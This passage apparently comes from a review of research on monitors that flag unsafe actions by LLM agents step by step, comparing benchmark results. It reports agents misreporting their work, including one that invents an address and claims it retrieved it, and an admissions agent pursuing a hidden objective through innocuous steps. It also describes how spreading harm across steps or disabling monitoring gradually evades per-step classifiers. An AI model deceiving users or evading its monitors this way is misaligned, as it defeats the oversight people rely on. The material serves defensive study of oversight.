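This gives targets of 0.26 three steps before the harmful action, 0.51 two steps before and 1 immediately before. Moving the file therefore has a target of 1 if the agent creates the link in the next step, and 0 in a run without a link. Over many runs, the classifier learns how often such a move leads to harm. StepSafe's benign twins train it to allow the move and judge the creation of the link.

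On SafetyDrift, a benchmark where risk accumulates gradually, DreamGuard's forecasting monitor intervened before the first hazard in 96.3% of unsafe runs and flagged 3.7% of safe ones. Those percentages match 26 of 27 and 1 of 27, so the test set was probably tiny. The alarms came an average of 3.63 steps before the hazard, so many came on steps where the training target would have been zero. The monitor may have responded to the kind of task rather than to preparation for harm. On ASSE-Security, where hazards are more immediate, it gave advance warning in only 34.8% of unsafe runs and flagged 9.8% of safe ones.

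### A malicious context and an unsafe action

An agent can read a malicious instruction and ignore it. StepGuard therefore classifies separately whether the context contains a source of risk and whether the agent's action is unsafe. DriftNet's label for failed injections serves a similar purpose, but StepGuard can also assess an action before it runs.

To teach the difference, Zheng and colleagues generated groups of four runs. In the first, the agent takes an unsafe action. The second and third have the same history, but in one the agent refuses, and in the other it notices the risk and completes the task safely. The fourth uses the same tools for a harmless task, so that the monitor can't treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. Adding these harmless uses raised F1 on one test of harmful tool calls from 69.2 to 75.2.

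Adding labels for unfinished runs raised StepGuard's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 80.4% to 83.8%. Those benchmarks score completed runs, so the gain doesn't show that StepGuard located the first unsafe action sooner.

In live tests on two injection benchmarks, StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77.3% on average, while the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. The trade-off was much worse on AgentHarm, where users directly request harmful actions. The score for malicious behavior fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. If a monitor's performance changes this much between injection and misuse, neither result reliably predicts how well it would detect sabotage. A saboteur's context may contain no external source of risk, so the monitor would have only the action to judge.

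### Locating errors in long runs

Errors are closer to sabotage in one respect, because the unsafe action originates with the agent. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacks the agent. In one, a hotel address lookup fails, and the agent invents an address and says it retrieved it. Most of the unsafe runs are synthetic, made by inserting one to three errors into safe ones.

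Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at separating unsafe runs from safe ones, with an average F1 of 80.3. Its F1 for finding the risky steps was only 59.4, even though any guess within three steps of the right one counted as correct. Human evaluators scored 89.6. When Claude also had to name the right kind of error out of five, its score fell to 45.9.

Wang and colleagues then cut off each unsafe run after its first risky action and compared it with partial records of safe runs. Their published scores imply the following rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

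| Record | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.5% | 24% |
| Partial, with the first risky action last | 40% | 6.5% |

Claude missed 60% of the unsafe runs even though the transcripts included the onset of the unsafe behavior. Part of the drop in detection reflects greater caution about flagging runs, since Claude also flagged fewer safe ones. But without the later steps, the gap between the flag rates for unsafe and safe runs shrank from 63 percentage points to 34, so those steps probably helped Claude recognize the error. The two samples differ, however, and complete runs may also be easier to flag because they contain further errors. In either case, evidence that appears after an action can't be used to prevent it.

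### Harm spread over acceptable steps

Harmful behavior is hardest for a monitor to catch one step at a time when no single step looks bad. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built 2,653 tasks in which a series of plausible instructions leads toward a harmful goal. They tested four safety classifiers on these instructions, first showing them one step alone and then more steps together.

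| Classifier | First step | First two | First three | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 4.11% | 11.61% | 22.04% | 27.03% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 2.30% | 5.28% | 11.46% | 16.59% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 1.36% | 3.58% | 9.52% | 15.30% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.87% | 3.51% | 10.32% | 16.21% |

Every classifier flagged fewer than 5% of first steps. The classifiers did considerably better when given every step, but the best one still missed almost three quarters of the tasks. Larger versions of Qwen3Guard did no better than the smallest, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that the training data are the bottleneck.

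Some of the first steps may have been harmless, so a low detection rate there isn't entirely a failure. But harm often began early. When one coding model carried out the tasks in three agent systems, a judge that knew the harmful goal found harmful behavior after the first step in 23–34% of runs, and after the third in 45–68%. The classifiers had a harder job than the judge because they saw only the instructions, not the agent's actions. They were also built to moderate text. The test included no harmless tasks, so the extra detections might have come with extra false alarms.

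*PreAct-Bench* (2026) goes further and gives the monitor only the steps before the first openly unethical act. Its 1,000 runs form matching pairs, one ethical and one unethical. In one unethical run, an agent handling university admissions publishes criteria, adjusts the weights of a scoring rubric and discusses which applicants suit which faculty members. Each step is defensible on its own, but together they set up the process to favor pre-selected candidates. Because the agent pursues a hidden objective, this is closer to sabotage than the behavior in most agent benchmarks.

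| Monitor | Average F1 before the overt act |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.907 |
| Gemma3-27B, prompted | 0.839 |
| Linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.774 |
| Flagging every run | 0.667 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 0.175–0.261 |

A monitor that flags everything already gets 0.667 on balanced data, so the top three scores are less impressive than they look. Even so, people and some models could often tell where a run was heading before anything overtly wrong had happened, which is the best evidence against relying on the onset alone. Many weak signs can add up to as much evidence as one revealing step, as with the assistant that grows slightly more flattering with each reply.

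The human score may be somewhat too high, because *PreAct-Bench* excludes annotators whose F1 was below 0.3. The runs are also fictional, written by GPT-5-mini. Its first drafts of unethical steps contained giveaway phrases such as "frame as". A later rewriting step replaced these phrases, but subtler traces of the hidden objective may have remained, and a real saboteur might leave fewer.

Another approach is to forecast what a proposed action will lead to and block it if the forecast is risky. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models as forecasters in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In office-style tasks, it raised the safety scores of all four agents by 2.7 to 10 points, but it used over six times as many tokens and lowered task completion for three of them. Results on household tasks were mixed. Forecasts became less reliable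 further ahead. Some of the safety gains persisted when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, so the benefit may have come partly from making the agent reconsider.

### When a monitor needs the history

The latest step is enough to identify some violations. For example, if the policy never allows an agent to switch off its logs, a simple rule can block the command regardless of what happened earlier in the run.

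More often, whether an action is allowed depends on what happened earlier. Sending customer data to an auditor is a breach unless the customer agreed to it at step 4. The monitor needs the history to judge the action, but it should still decide at the moment of sending. StepSafe's paired examples that differ only in a permission or a recipient train a monitor for this case.

An ablation of DreamGuard on ASSE-Security gives an idea of how much each kind of evidence contributes.

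| Version of DreamGuard | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| No memory of earlier steps | 100% | 73.7% |
| No score for the immediate hazard | 37.5% | 7.1% |
| No score for accumulating risk | 83.4% | 24.9% |

Without the immediate score, the monitor missed most unsafe runs, and without memory it flagged most safe ones. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds on another benchmark, so some of these differences reflect poor calibration rather than missing information. The results still suggest that accumulated risk is a poor substitute for judging the current action.

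If no single action crosses a boundary, the monitor has to add up evidence from many steps. For example, if ten small changes together disable a monitoring system, scoring the tenth change alone would miss the problem. The monitor could instead compare what the system would record after that change with what it recorded before the first. The monitor will usually be less certain in such cases than when one action crosses a boundary, so its response should depend on what the agent is about to do. While the operator can still undo everything, the monitor can let the work proceed or ask a question. The same level of suspicion may justify stopping the agent before an irreversible action.
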